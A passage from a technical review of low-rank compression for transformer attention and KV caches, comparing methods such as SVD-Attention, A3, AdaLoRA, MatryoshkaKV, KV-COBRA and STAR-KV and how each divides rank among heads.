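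The method saves little computation across the whole model because it truncates only the query-key part of three or four layers. At ε = 0.1, Sanyal and colleagues report 0.8% to 1.5% fewer arithmetic operations (FLOPs). The 0.83% reported for layers 0 to 2 of DistilBERT, a small language model, looks like an error, since truncating only layers 0 and 1 saved 1.79%. Adding WANDA, which removes individual weights, raised the savings to between 8% and 11%, but most of that came from WANDA.

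### Equal thresholds do unequal damage

The effect of a given ε depends heavily on which layers are truncated. Sanyal and colleagues truncated MiniLM, another small language model, with ε = 0.3 and tested it on NewsQA. F1 was 55.58 when they truncated the flagged layers, 9 to 11, and 5.94 when they truncated the same number of layers elsewhere. In the language model Llama-2-7B, with ε = 0.1, truncating layers 8 to 11 raised perplexity from 5.47 to 5.58, while truncating layers 4 to 7 raised it to 8.11.

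The ViT-B results, also at ε = 0.1, show that the number of modes removed doesn't explain the difference:

| Layers truncated | Accuracy | FLOPs saved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.08% | – |
| 0 to 2 | 77.22% | 2.47% |
| 3 to 5 | 77.92% | 1.09% |
| 6 to 8 (flagged) | 77.94% | 0.76% |
| 9 to 11 | 71.63% | 0.62% |

All of ViT-B's layers have the same width, so the savings are proportional to the number of modes removed. Layers 9 to 11 lost a quarter as many modes as layers 0 to 2, but the damage to accuracy was about two and a half times as large. The score may undervalue modes whose queries are nearly constant, which could explain this result, since Herr and colleagues found the strongest shared preferences for certain keys in the deepest layers. Or the last layers may simply be more sensitive to any change. Repeating the test with uncentred queries would help distinguish between these explanations.

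It is also unclear from the table how to identify the safe layers. The flagged layers lost fewer modes than layers 0 to 2, so a low retained rank can't be what distinguishes them. If the choice of layers relied on accuracy after truncation, comparing flagged with unflagged layers is partly circular. Someone using the method on a new model should measure the damage from truncation layer by layer.

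Which layers are safe to truncate also seems to depend on the task, most clearly in the final layers. Truncating the last three layers of ViT-B lowered accuracy by 9.45 points, and truncating the last four of Swin-B, another image classifier, lowered it by 3.83. Truncating the last four layers of DPT-Large, which labels every pixel of an image, did not hurt performance, and in RoBERTa the last four were the flagged layers. Sanyal and colleagues suggest that labelling pixels and finding answer spans require the early and middle layers to preserve detail about each token, while classifiers do most of their task-specific work in the late layers. This is plausible, but the models also differ in architecture and training. A cleaner test would be to fine-tune one pretrained model on both kinds of task.

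One reason for the unequal damage is that ε, like an energy threshold, does not account for how much the model relies on each head. Even within a single head, how much an error matters depends on how close the scores are. Zhang measured recall, the share of a query's 64 most attended tokens that the truncated head also ranks in its top 64, in the language model LLaMA-3.1-8B. Giving every head 32 of its 128 dimensions produced a median recall of 79.9%. Setting ranks by a common energy threshold, with the same average of 32 but a range from 3 to 78, produced a slightly lower median of 79.4%. Zhang concludes that rank should depend on the gaps between scores near the cut-off instead of spectral energy.

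### Whitening the inputs before the decomposition

SVD-Attention decomposes the weights first and uses data only to choose among the resulting modes. Many other compression methods use the data before the decomposition, which changes the modes. For a weight matrix W and calibration inputs X, they look for the low-rank matrix W̃ that keeps XW̃ as close as possible to XW. If C = X^T X / n, where n is the number of tokens, the squared error between XW̃ and XW is proportional to the squared error between C^(1/2) W̃ and C^(1/2) W. These methods therefore multiply W by C^(1/2), truncate the SVD of the product, and undo the multiplication.

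This step is called whitening because it accounts for the inputs' unequal sizes and the correlations between them. Its advantage, as Zhu, Mi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Different Prompts, Different Ranks*, is that each singular value of the whitened matrix equals the output error from dropping that component. *CARE* (2026) applies the idea to the key and value projections separately.

Whitening W_K alone doesn't account for the queries, so it can use rank on key directions that barely affect the scores. *A3* (Wong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead whitens both sides of M_h, truncating the SVD of C^(1/2) M_h C^(1/2) and then undoing both multiplications. Without RoPE, this minimizes the squared error in the calibration scores for a given rank.

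SVD-Attention can keep modes that a head doesn't need, because it scores each mode separately. Suppose two modes have equal singular values, and each token has equal query components along them but opposite key components. The two modes' contributions then cancel in every attention score, so the head could do without both. SVD-Attention gives both modes the same score, which may be high, while the method of Wong and colleagues removes them.

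Wong and colleagues compared their method with CLOVER, which uses no data, and Palu, which whitens the key and value projections separately. They tested all three on MPT-7B and MPT-30B, language models without RoPE. The table gives perplexity on a sample of general text after each method removed the same share of the parameters and the KV cache.

| Model and share removed | CLOVER (no data) | Palu (separate) | A3 (both sides) |
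|---|---|---|---|
| MPT-7B, 20% | 48.11 | 9.67 | 8.88 |
| MPT-7B, 40% | 383 | 11.51 | 9.90 |
| MPT-30B, 20% | 11.52 | 7.91 | 7.71 |
| MPT-30B, 40% | 18.00 | 8.99 | 8.33 |

Using data at all mattered far more than treating queries and keys together. These results also cover the value side, so they don't isolate the effect of the query-key rank. *RACE* (2026), which removes pairs of coordinates from queries and keys, offers a more direct comparison. The relative error in the scores was 10.5% when it chose coordinates using both queries and keys, 11.2% using keys alone and 11.6% using queries alone.

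Wong and colleagues don't centre the inputs on either the query or the key side, so their method preserves modes with constant queries but can also use rank on constant keys, whose effect softmax cancels. Zhang centres only the keys, which preserves the constant-query modes without using rank on constant keys. At 32 dimensions per head on LLaMA-3.1-8B, this gave a median recall of 79.9%, compared with 74.8% for keeping the directions in which the keys vary most and 36.6% for truncating the weights without data. Adjusting for RoPE raised the median to 86.1%. However, better recall didn't reliably improve the model's predictions, and Zhang makes no claim about perplexity.

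### How much sample data, and of what kind

SVD-Attention needs very little data in the layers where truncation is safe. When Sanyal and colleagues varied RoBERTa's calibration set from 100 to 19,548 SQuAD examples, F1 after truncating the layers flagged as safe stayed within 0.25 points. On MiniLM, a single example gave the same F1 as 256. The sample mattered more in RoBERTa's critical layers, 4 to 7, where F1 ranged from 51.76 to 56.95, but the ranking of the layer groups never changed.

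The order also held for a SQuAD-trained RoBERTa calibrated on SQuAD and tested on NewsQA. F1 was 57.95 without truncation, 56.25 with the flagged layers truncated and 25.87 with the critical ones truncated. This is a fairly mild change of data, since both datasets consist of questions about English prose.

Whitening appears to be more sensitive to the choice of calibration data than SVD-Attention. Zhu and colleagues compressed the language model LLaMA-7B with different calibration sets and found that performance consistently fell when the test data came from a different source than the calibration data. It fell most after calibration on specialised text such as maths problems. The strongest components mattered for every dataset, but the importance of the weaker ones varied. A plausible reason for whitening's greater sensitivity is that it estimates a full matrix and derives the directions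 from it, while SVD-Attention estimates only two variances per mode and chooses among fixed directions. Zhu and colleagues also tested larger changes of data, which may explain part of the difference.

Zhang found a similar dependence on the type of text. Calibrating on literature and testing on non-fiction, or the reverse, lowered recall by 5 to 7 points, and switching between prose and code lowered it by 8 to 17. The method still did better than keeping the directions of greatest key variance in all nine combinations of calibration and test text.

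A longer sample can make the result worse. Many heads direct much of their attention to the first token regardless of the text, a pattern called an attention sink. Zhang tested LLaMA-3.1-8B on 32K-token texts, using the compressed keys to select 128 tokens per query for exact attention. Perplexity was 14.2 after calibration on 512 tokens and 64.3 after calibration on 4,096. The first token's unusual key was a smaller part of the average in the longer sample, so the compressed keys no longer represented it well and the heads often failed to select it. Always including the first four tokens lowered perplexity to about 10.1 with either sample.

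The key-side variance in SVD-Attention has the same weakness. If one key among n has component b along a mode and the others have none, the variance is about b²/n. The mode's score therefore falls as the calibration texts get longer, even if every query relies on that key.

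## Dividing a fixed total rank among heads by importance

A threshold gives each head its own rank but doesn't set the total in advance. Sanyal and colleagues use the same ε for every head, so someone with room for exactly 2,000 modes would have to try different values of ε until the total fitted. The alternative is to fix the total, called the rank budget, and divide it among the heads by importance.

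### The allocation problem

Let L_h(r) be the harm to the model when head h keeps only r modes, and let B be the rank budget. The problem is to choose the ranks that

minimise L_1(r_1) + L_2(r_2) + … subject to r_1 + r_2 + … = B

There are too many combinations to try them all, but the problem becomes easy if we assume that the harm from different heads adds up, as in the formula, and that each further mode helps a head no more than the one before. The best method is then to start with no modes and repeatedly add whichever remaining mode, in any head, reduces the loss most, until B modes are in use.

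Any other division of the same total must give some head fewer modes than the method does and some other head more. Moving one mode from the second head to the first can't raise the total loss, because the first head gains a mode that the method picked and the second loses one that the method passed over. Repeating such moves turns the other division into the method's own without ever raising the loss, so the other division can't have had a lower loss.

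The method is equivalent to keeping every mode whose benefit exceeds a single cut-off, chosen for the whole model so that B modes remain.

Suppose the budget is four modes across the two example heads, which have singular values (8, 2, 1, 1) and (4, 4, 4, 4). If harm is squared error in M_h, removing a mode adds its squared singular value to the harm. These squares are 64, 4, 1 and 1 in the first head and 16 for each mode in the second. The four largest are the 64 and three of the 16s, so the first head gets rank 1 and the second gets rank 3.

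| Ranks | Error left in head 1 | Error left in head 2 | Total | Total if head 1 counts tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 4 | 70 | 0 | 70 | 700 |
| 1 and 3 | 6 | 16 | 22 | 76 |
| 2 and 2 | 2 | 32 | 34 | 52 |
| 3 and 1 | 1 | 48 | 49 | 58 |
| 4 and 0 | 0 | 64 | 64 | 64 |

Global selection leaves an error of 22, compared with 34 for equal ranks. But if an error in the first head harms the model ten times as much as the same error in the second, the first head's modes count as 640, 40, 10 and 10, and the best split is the equal one, 2 and 2. You can't tell from the singular values alone which case applies.

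*Advancing SVD-based LLM Compression via Layer-Wise Error Model Search* (2026) makes the same point about whole weight matrices. Losing 10% of the spectral energy in a feed-forward matrix may affect the output differently from losing 10% in an attention matrix. The singular values show how a matrix's error grows as its rank falls, but not how much that error affects the output, which requires a separate estimate.

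### When the assumptions fail

Squared error in M_h satisfies both assumptions, but the model's real loss may not. Suppose two modes of head A are useful mainly together, so that the first reduces the loss by 1 and the second by a further 10, while head B's two modes reduce it by 3 each. With a budget of two modes, the method picks both of head B's for a gain of 6 and misses the gain of 11 from head A. Dynamic programming avoids this mistake by adding heads one at a time and recording the lowest loss achievable for every possible total rank, but it requires more computation.

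The loss from reducing several heads' ranks together can also differ from the sum of the losses from reducing each one alone. If two heads do the same job, removing both may hurt the model much more than removing just one. Errors in early layers also change the inputs of later ones. *KV-COBRA* (Ha, Lee and Jeon, 2026) compressed the cached keys of LLaMA-3.1-8B in one quarter of the layers at a time. The four increases in perplexity added up to 4.03, but compressing all the layers at once raised perplexity by 7.72.

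The same experiment shows that the weights matter. Error in the most sensitive quarter of the layers did 2.5 to 5.9 times as much damage as an equal amount of estimated error in the least sensitive quarter. The sensitive layers were the earliest ones in LLaMA, those in the first half of Mistral-7B, and the middle and later ones in Qwen2.5-7B, so no fixed rule such as "protect the early layers" would suit all three.

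Modes can also differ in how many parameters they use. In a typical model, each mode of M_h uses one column of W_Q and one column of W_K, so the number is the same for every head. When a method pools components from matrices of different shapes, as *UniRank* (2026) does, a component of an m-by-n matrix uses m + n parameters, so it makes sense to rank components by benefit per parameter. This ranking can miss the best solution when the last component needs more parameters than remain. With grouped-query attention, several query heads share one stored key direction, so its benefit is the sum over those heads.

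### How AdaLoRA divides a budget

The best-known budget method is AdaLoRA, which Zhang and colleagues designed for fine-tuning. It divides rank among updates to whole projection matrices, not among heads, but many later methods follow its design. LoRA gives every update the same rank. This seemed wasteful because Zhang and colleagues found that, with a fixed number of trainable parameters, updating the feed-forward matrices worked better than updating the attention matrices, and updating the top layers worked better than updating the bottom ones.

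AdaLoRA writes each update as a product of three matrices:

W = W_0 + PΛQ

Here P has r columns, Q has r rows, and Λ is diagonal, so the update has the form of an SVD. Each triplet consists of one diagonal value λ_i and the matching column of P and row of Q, and corresponds to one singular mode of the update. Λ starts at zero, so fine-tuning starts from the unchanged model.

In a true SVD, the columns of P and the rows of Q would be perpendicular and have length 1. Recomputing an SVD for every matrix during training would be slow, so AdaLoRA adds a penalty to the training loss:

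γ (‖PᵀP − I‖² + ‖QQᵀ − I‖²)

The squared double bars mean the sum of squared entries, and γ is a constant between 0.1 and 0.5. The penalty is zero exactly when both conditions hold. In a run on SST-2, a sentiment dataset, both terms quickly fell to about 0.001. Without the penalty, triplets could overlap, and removing one could change the update by much more or less than one would expect from its λ.

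The next step is to score the triplets. The sensitivity of a trainable number w is

I(w) = |w · ∂L/∂w|

which estimates how much the loss L would change if w became zero. Since each estimate comes from a small batch of examples, it is noisy. AdaLoRA therefore keeps a running average Ī of the sensitivity and a running average Ū of how far the latest sensitivity is from Ī:

Ī ← 0.85 Ī + 0.15 I

Ū ← 0.85 Ū + 0.15 |I − Ī|

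The score of w is s(w) = Ī · Ū. A number with an uncertain sensitivity scores higher than one with a steady sensitivity of the same average size, so AdaLoRA is less likely to remove something that may yet prove useful. A triplet's score is the sum of s(λ_i), the average score in its column of P, and the average score in its row of Q. Averaging prevents triplets from large matrices from scoring higher just because they contain more numbers.

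AdaLoRA periodically sorts the triplets from all matrices together, typically every 100 steps on the larger datasets, keeps the best b(t), and sets λ to zero in the rest. It leaves their columns of P and rows of Q in place, so training can make λ grow again before the next cut. The gradient of λ_i is p_iᵀ G q_iᵀ, where p_i is the column of P, q_i is the row of Q, and G is the gradient with respect to the whole matrix. This gradient is generally nonzero even when λ_i is zero. In ordinary LoRA, if a column of B and the matching row of A are both set to zero, they stay at zero because each one's gradient is proportional to the other.

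The budget b(t) falls gradually. It starts at b(0), about 1.5 times the final budget b(T), and stays there for t_i steps. It then follows a cubic curve,

b(t) = b(T) + (b(0) − b(T)) · (1 − (t − t_i)/(T − t_i − t_f))³

and stays at b(T) for the last t_f steps. (The formula printed in the paper also subtracts t_f in the numerator of the fraction, which would make the budget jump above b(0) when the decline should begin. This is presumably a misprint.) With 72 matrices, an initial rank of 12 and a final average of 8, the total falls from 864 to 576. Halfway through the decline it is already down to 612, so AdaLoRA makes most of its cuts early and leaves time for the remaining triplets to adjust.

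### What AdaLoRA's results show about unequal ranks

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned DeBERTaV3-base on question answering and on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. They also fine-tuned BART-large on summarization and scored its summaries with ROUGE-2, which measures the overlap in word pairs with a reference summary. Each budget is a number of trainable parameters or a percentage of the number trained in full fine-tuning.

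| Test | Budget | LoRA | AdaLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE average | about 0.3 million | 88.15 | 88.86 |
| GLUE average | about 1.3 million | 88.34 | 89.31 |
| SQuAD 2.0, F1 | 0.08% | 87.5 | 88.7 |
| SQuAD 2.0, F1 | 0.65% | 88.0 | 88.9 |
| XSum, ROUGE-2 | 1.10% | 20.20 | 21.13 |
| CNN/DailyMail, ROUGE-2 | 2.20% | 21.84 | 21.89 |

AdaLoRA did better in almost every comparison, usually by about a point. It took about 11% more time per epoch on MNLI, one of the GLUE tasks, and used hardly any more memory. It assigned most of its rank to feed-forward matrices and upper layers.

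These comparisons mix two changes, because AdaLoRA also replaces BA with PΛQ. One ablation separates them by using the new form and the penalty but keeping the ranks equal. It gives the accuracy on SST-2 as follows:

| Method | 0.08% budget | 0.16% budget | 0.65% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 94.38 | 94.95 | 94.95 |
| PΛQ form, equal ranks | 95.33 | 95.18 | 95.53 |
| AdaLoRA | 95.64 | 95.80 | 96.10 |

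On SST-2, dividing the rank unequally added 0.31, 0.62 and 0.57 points, or roughly three to five of the 872 test sentences. At the smallest budget, three quarters of AdaLoRA's advantage came from its new form rather than from the unequal ranks. On MNLI, with about 20,000 test examples, unequal ranks added 0.43 points at the 0.16% budget and 0.15 at the 0.65% budget. AdaLoRA also starts with 50% more rank than it ends with, which may account for part of the gain.

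Keeping masked triplets recoverable also seems to help. When Zhang and colleagues removed columns and rows from ordinary LoRA using the same scores and schedule, accuracy on SST-2 at the 0.16% budget was 94.50%, compared with 95.80% for masked triplets.

The evidence for the elaborate score is weaker. At the same budget, sensitivity without the uncertainty term gave 95.30, and ranking triplets by |λ| alone gave 95.41. Chen and Garner (2024), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of Adaptive Low-Rank Adaptation*, tested more scores with an optimiser that also estimates the uncertainty of each weight. With an average rank of 2, the GLUE average was 88.97 with sensitivity, 89.18 with the size of the weights and 88.95 with their certainty alone. Every score beat LoRA's 88.54 by more than the scores differed from one another. AdaLoRA removes only a third of its initial rank, so Chen and Garner suggest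 that scores that disagree in the middle of the ranking may still remove much the same triplets.

*FlexLoRA* (Liu, Si and Jia, 2026) criticises AdaLoRA for sorting triplets from different matrices in one list and for never letting a matrix grow beyond its initial rank. FlexLoRA scores each matrix by the entropy of its energy shares, then moves rank from matrices with low entropy to those with high entropy. A new triplet starts with λ = 0, so adding it doesn't change the output.

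FlexLoRA averaged 89.1 on GLUE, compared with 88.1 for AdaLoRA, but much of that gap comes from a weak baseline. On QQP, which tests whether two questions mean the same thing, AdaLoRA scored 87.2 in this comparison, while Zhang and colleagues had reported 92.2 for it. The entropy score ignores the size of the update, so a tiny update with evenly spread values is rated more important than a large one with a few dominant values.

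### Adapting the idea to heads

An AdaLoRA-style method for heads would score the modes of M_h instead of the triplets of an update. The SVD supplies the starting directions, so no penalty is needed unless training continues. Removing every triplet from an AdaLoRA update still leaves the pretrained weights, but removing every mode of M_h zeroes all the scores that depend on both tokens, and without biases the head then attends uniformly. Keeping at least one mode per head is therefore a sensible precaution. *BELT* (2026), which learns its ranks during training, keeps at least one component of each head's key and value projections.

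The score has to change as well. Let G be the gradient of the average loss with respect to M_h. Removing mode i changes M_h by −σ_i u_i v_iᵀ, so the loss changes by approximately

ΔL ≈ −σ_i g_i + ½ σ_i² c_i

where g_i = u_iᵀ G v_i is the slope of the average loss as σ_i varies, and c_i is the curvature, the rate at which that slope changes. The first term is the first-order estimate and the second term is the second-order correction.

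Near a trained minimum, the average slope of the loss is close to zero in every direction, because the examples whose loss would fall with a larger σ_i balance those whose loss would fall with a smaller one. A near-zero average slope therefore doesn't mean that a mode is useless.

For example, suppose a mode has σ = 2 and the losses on two examples are ½(σ − 1)² and ½(σ − 3)². Removing the mode by setting σ to zero raises the average loss from 0.5 to 2.5. The slopes at σ = 2 are +1 and −1, which average to zero, so the first-order estimate of the increase is zero. The curvature is 1, so the second-order term is ½ × 2² × 1 = 2, which equals the actual increase.

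Computing curvature directly is expensive for a large model. The usual substitute is the diagonal of the Fisher information, which in practice is the average of the squared slopes from individual examples. In the example this is (1² + 1²)/2 = 1, the same as the curvature. The two agree near a minimum if the loss is a negative log-probability and the model's predicted probabilities match the data. The score for a mode is then

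S_i = ½ σ_i² × (average of the squared slopes)

Squaring prevents the slopes from cancelling. AdaLoRA's absolute value only partly prevents this, because it is applied to the gradient of a whole batch, where opposite slopes have already cancelled. The cancellation matters less during fine-tuning, when the model is still moving towards a new minimum. Chen and Garner connect sensitivity to the Fisher information through the signal-to-noise ratio, which is a weight's size divided by its estimated standard deviation. The inverse of that standard deviation is roughly proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, so it behaves like the size of the gradient. The ratio is therefore similar to sensitivity, which multiplies a weight by its gradient.

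Compression methods for whole weight matrices differ in which term they use. *IO-SVD* (2026) uses the magnitude of the first-order change. *Zero Sum SVD* (2026) uses the signed change and removes components in an order that keeps the running total near zero. Near a minimum, this balancing offers limited protection because the second-order terms it ignores are all positive or zero for single removals, so they can't cancel. *SAFE-SVD* (2026), a method for neural networks that model physical systems, uses a second-order estimate and picks the components with the highest scores across all layers.

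Even a second-order score is only a local approximation, and removing a head's largest mode is not a small change. Summing separate scores also ignores interactions between modes. Recomputing the scores after each round of cuts, as AdaLoRA does, would reduce these errors. RoPE adds another difficulty because the modes of M_h describe the head only at distance zero.

### Searching for ranks by measuring the output

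The next three methods divide rank among heads or groups of heads in trained models. All shorten the cached keys, which limits the rank of M_h but doesn't select its modes.

*MatryoshkaKV* (Lin, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) measures how each cut affects the model's output instead of using an importance formula. It first uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the perpendicular directions in which each head's cached keys vary most, and does the same for the values. It then trains these directions to keep the compressed model's predictions close to the original's. During training, each head uses only its first r directions, with r changing at random, so the most useful directions end up first. The training took 30 GPU-hours and just under 200 million tokens.

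The search for ranks then proceeds as follows:

1. Start with all 128 directions for every head's keys and values.
2. For each head, try removing 16 key directions, and separately 16 value directions. Measure how far the model's predicted probabilities move from the original's on a few examples of the task.
3. Make the cut that moves them least.
4. Repeat until the cache is small enough.

The search measures the whole model's output after every cut, so it doesn't rely on the losses from separate cuts adding up. It can still miss a better combination, and it is slow. LLaMA2-7B has 1,024 heads, so each step has 2,048 possible cuts, and reducing the cache to 37.5% takes 10,240 steps. Trying them all at every step would take about 20 million measurements. Lin and colleagues propose accepting several cuts at once to speed this up.

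They also tested equal ranks with the same directions, which is a proper uniform baseline. The table gives LLaMA2-7B's average accuracy on six multiple-choice benchmarks. The unmodified model scored 61.16.

| Cache kept | PCA, equal | PCA, searched | Trained, equal | Trained, searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 87.5% | 36.05 | 61.25 | 60.67 | 61.74 |
| 75% | 33.96 | 60.67 | 60.46 | 61.55 |
| 62.5% | 33.95 | 58.31 | 60.17 | 60.49 |
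| 50% | 33.57 | 43.07 | 58.27 | 59.11 |
| 37.5% | 32.76 | 33.14 | 55.02 | 56.94 |

When the directions are untrained, removing an eighth of them from every head brings accuracy down almost to guessing, while removing the same total from well-chosen heads does no measurable harm. Presumably a few heads need even their weakest 16 directions. Training the directions makes the division of rank matter much less, and searching for ranks then adds only 0.3 to 1.9 points. On Mistral-7B with trained directions, the search made no difference at 87.5% and added 1.64 points at 37.5%.

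These gains don't come only from differences between heads. At the 37.5% budget, the search kept 32.28% of the key cache and 42.72% of the value cache, and it gave more to the early layers. A baseline with equal ranks within each layer, and separate totals for keys and values, would show how much of the gain comes from varying ranks among heads. The search also uses examples from the task being tested, while the equal division uses none.

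Lin and colleagues project queries and keys onto the same r directions after RoPE has rotated them, so the score for any pair of positions is a sum of at most r products. But a fixed projection generally doesn't commute with the rotations. As a result, the scores can depend on the tokens' absolute positions as well as the distance between them, and there is no single truncated M_h to examine.

### Dividing rank among groups of similar heads

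*DynaCalKV* (Nguyen and Dang, 2026) divides rank among groups of heads within a layer. It clusters heads with similar key representations and factors each group's part of W_K into two thin matrices, so the heads in a group share one short stored vector. It builds on ReCalKV, which uses fixed groups of four heads and equal ranks.

Each group first gets a share of the layer's rank in proportion to its total spectral energy. This is a poor starting point, because total energy measures the size of a matrix rather than how many modes are needed to approximate it. If the two example heads were groups, their energies of 70 and 64 would give them two modes each, with an error of 34 instead of 22. The method then lowers ranks one at a time until the parameters fit the limit, always choosing the group that loses the least energy relative to its share of the heads. This step uses the value of the next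 mode, but it can only lower ranks, not move them between groups.

Comparing DynaCalKV with ReCalKV doesn't isolate the division of rank, because both the groups and the totals differ. DynaCalKV used fewer key parameters in all three models:

| Model | Key parameters | Average of six short tasks | LongBench average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −18% | −0.15 | −8.03 |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | −16% | −0.81 | −1.02 |
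| SmolLM2-1.7B | −65% | +0.44 | not informative |

On short tasks, the smaller key projections lowered scores little or not at all. SmolLM2 scored near zero on long texts with every method, so those scores can't be used to judge the ranks. Nguyen and Dang attribute Llama's large drop on long texts to grouped-query attention, because each of its eight key heads per layer already serves several query heads, which leaves little redundancy to remove. This explanation fits the results, but only one of the three models uses grouped-query attention. Comparing both methods with the same number of parameters would test the unequal ranks more fairly.

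### Choosing rank and precision together

A cached key takes less memory if it has fewer coordinates or if each coordinate has fewer bits. KV-COBRA chooses the number of coordinates and the bits per coordinate for each head. With a head dimension of 128 and an average of one bit per dimension, a head has 128 bits per key and could store 64 coordinates at 2 bits each or 32 at 4 bits.

Ha and colleagues find each head's main key directions before RoPE and give direction i a weight w_i. If the head keeps r directions at b bits each, they estimate its error as

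D(r, b) = (sum of w_i over dropped directions) + (2^(−2b)/12) × (sum of w_i over kept directions)

Suppose a head's four directions have weights 64, 4, 1 and 1, and the head has 8 bits per key. Keeping all four directions at 2 bits each gives an error of 0.36, keeping two at 4 bits each gives 2.02, and keeping one at 8 bits gives 6.00. If the head has only 4 bits per key, and each coordinate needs at least 2, keeping two directions is best, with an error of 2.35. In real models with an average of 2 bits per dimension, the chosen ranks ranged from about 16 to 100.

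KV-COBRA then shifts bits towards heads with above-average error, in five rounds. This is a quicker approximation of the theoretically best division, in which every head would gain equally from one more bit. The resulting division is stable. With different calibration texts or sample sizes, the heads' budgets had a correlation of at least 0.98 with the original ones.

One version weights directions by key variance alone. The other multiplies key variance by the mean square of the queries along the same direction. On RULER with 4,096-token texts and one bit per dimension, the second version raised accuracy from 67.1% to 76.0% on LLaMA-3.1-8B, from 69.1% to 79.3% on Mistral-7B and from 63.0% to 64.9% on Qwen2.5-7B. The second version's weights depend on the queries, but its directions still come from the keys, so the result isn't a truncated SVD of M_h.

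The evidence that unequal division helps is less direct for KV-COBRA than for MatryoshkaKV. On LLaMA-3.1-70B at 1 bit per dimension, perplexity was 6.97 with KV-COBRA, 9.79 with KQ-SVD, the strongest rival, and 5.38 without compression. But this comparison is between whole methods, so it doesn't isolate the effect of unequal division. Ha and colleagues say that the choice of allocator barely matters at 2 bits per dimension or more.

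Their most useful experiment for other budget methods compares solvers. They replaced the quick approximation with dynamic programming, which finds the division with the lowest estimated error. It lowered the estimate by 12% to 16% but didn't reliably improve the model. They then measured the error of each option on sample data instead of using the formula. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text with one bit per dimension:

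| Method | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 5.71 | 4.77 | 6.07 |
| Quick solver, formula | 16.33 | 7.39 | 8.14 |
| Exact solver, formula | 17.55 | 7.17 | 7.98 |
| Exact solver, measured errors | 8.11 | 5.39 | 7.43 |

The formula underestimates the error at 2 bits by a factor of about 1.7, and by different amounts in different heads. An exact solver tends to pick the options whose errors the formula underestimates most. Measuring the errors instead fixed this and added only a few seconds to the calibration. On LLaMA, measuring removed more than three quarters of the perplexity increase that remained when the solver used the formula.

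## Learning each head's rank by training gates or thresholds

A search like MatryoshkaKV's has to choose among thousands of possible cuts at each step. Gradient descent could adjust all the ranks together after a single backward pass, but it needs a loss that changes smoothly with the ranks, and ranks are integers.

### Why a hard cut gives no useful gradient

Suppose a head keeps only the modes whose singular values exceed a threshold α. If the singular values are 8, 2, 1 and 1, any α between 2 and 8 gives rank 1, so the model's loss is constant over this range and its slope with respect to α is zero. When α falls below 2, the second mode returns with its full singular value of 2, and the loss jumps. The slope is therefore zero nearly everywhere and undefined at the jumps, so training can't use it to determine whether to raise or lower α.

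The usual remedy is to multiply each mode's singular value by a gate g, where 1 keeps the mode and 0 removes it. The loss changes smoothly with g, so training can use values in between, provided that every gate ends at 0 or 1.

A soft threshold makes each gate a smooth function of the difference between the mode's singular value and α. Each head then has one trainable number, α, and adjusting it changes the gates of modes whose singular values are near α.

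A relaxed binary mask has one trainable number w for each mode. At every training step, the method adds random noise to w, divides the sum by a constant called the temperature, and applies the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−x)) to get a gate between 0 and 1. At a low temperature, nearly every gate is close to 0 or 1, so the model trains both with and without the mode, but the gate is still differentiable with respect to w.

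A straight-through estimate uses a hard gate when computing the model's output but treats it as smooth when computing the gradient. A closed gate can then reopen, because the loss has a slope in the gate's value g even at g = 0. But that slope measures the effect of opening the gate slightly, and the gate can only open fully. Suppose the loss is ½(2g − 0.8)². It is 0.32 with the gate closed and 0.72 with it open, so the gate should stay closed. The slope is −1.6 at g = 0, which pushes the gate open, and 2.4 at g = 1, which pushes it closed, so the gate can keep flipping.

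All these methods also need something that pushes gates closed, since keeping an extra mode rarely raises the loss. A common choice is a sparsity penalty, such as adding λ times the sum of the gate values to the loss. If the loss increases from removing different modes add together, the best solution keeps exactly the modes whose removal would raise the loss by more than λ. This is the same single cut-off as in the budget problem, except that one sets the cut-off λ directly instead of the total number of modes.

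### STAR-KV: a trained threshold for each key head

STAR-KV, the cache-compression method from Bhatnagar and colleagues, learns a threshold α for the key projection of each head, and one for the values of each layer. It compares α with the singular values of the head's W_K, so it limits the rank of M_h without looking at the queries. During training, it replaces each singular value σ with

σ · tanh(s(σ − α)) if σ ≥ α, and 0 otherwise

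where tanh is a smooth curve that is 0 at 0 and approaches 1, and s sets how sharply it rises. With α = 1.5 and s = 2:

| σ | Calculation | Value used in training | Slope with respect to α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 × tanh(5) | 3.9996 | −0.0015 |
| 2 | 2 × tanh(1) | 1.52 | −1.68 |
| 1 | below α | 0 | 0 |

Almost all the information about where to put α comes from modes whose singular values are just above it. If shrinking the mode with σ = 2 hurts the model, the gradient pushes α down. However useful the mode with σ = 1 might be, it has no influence on α until α falls below 1.

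The training loss has two parts:

L = KL(original, compressed) + γ × (sum of e^(−α) over all thresholds)

The first part, called distillation, is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the compressed model's predicted probabilities are from the original's. The second part rewards high thresholds. Its upward pull on α is proportional to e^(−α), which is 1 at α = 0, 0.22 at α = 1.5 and 0.05 at α = 3. Compression is therefore fast at first and slows later, when the model needs to recover.

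Bhatnagar and colleagues train on 3,000 web documents, with γ = 0.1. They train both the thresholds, at a learning rate of 0.01, and the model's own weights, at 0.00002. After one pass through the data, which takes about six GPU-hours, they switch off the compression term and continue for 1,000 steps with distillation alone. They leave layers 0, 1 and 31 uncompressed because earlier work found them especially sensitive.

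A hard cut then removes every mode below its threshold and, by the paper's definition, leaves the others at full size. The mode that training had shrunk to 1.52 would return to 2, so the final model differs slightly from the trained one. A larger s reduces this mismatch but leaves fewer modes close enough to α to provide a gradient.

### How accurate STAR-KV is

The main comparison of STAR-KV with other ways of choosing ranks uses LongChat-7B, a language model for long conversations, with 75% of the KV cache removed. Average accuracy on common-sense questions fell by 26.33% with equal ranks, by 17.14% with ranks set by a Fisher-information score, and by 1.7% (from 61.53 to 60.49) with STAR-KV. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, equal ranks scored 37.52 and STAR-KV scored 71.63 under the same training settings.

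These gaps are much larger than those in the earlier comparisons, but they don't isolate the effect of varying rank across heads. The equal-rank version also uses the same rank for keys and values and across all layers, while STAR-KV can give more rank to values and to sensitive layers. As with MatryoshkaKV, testing the effect of per-head ranks would require a baseline that keeps each layer's totals but divides them equally among its heads.

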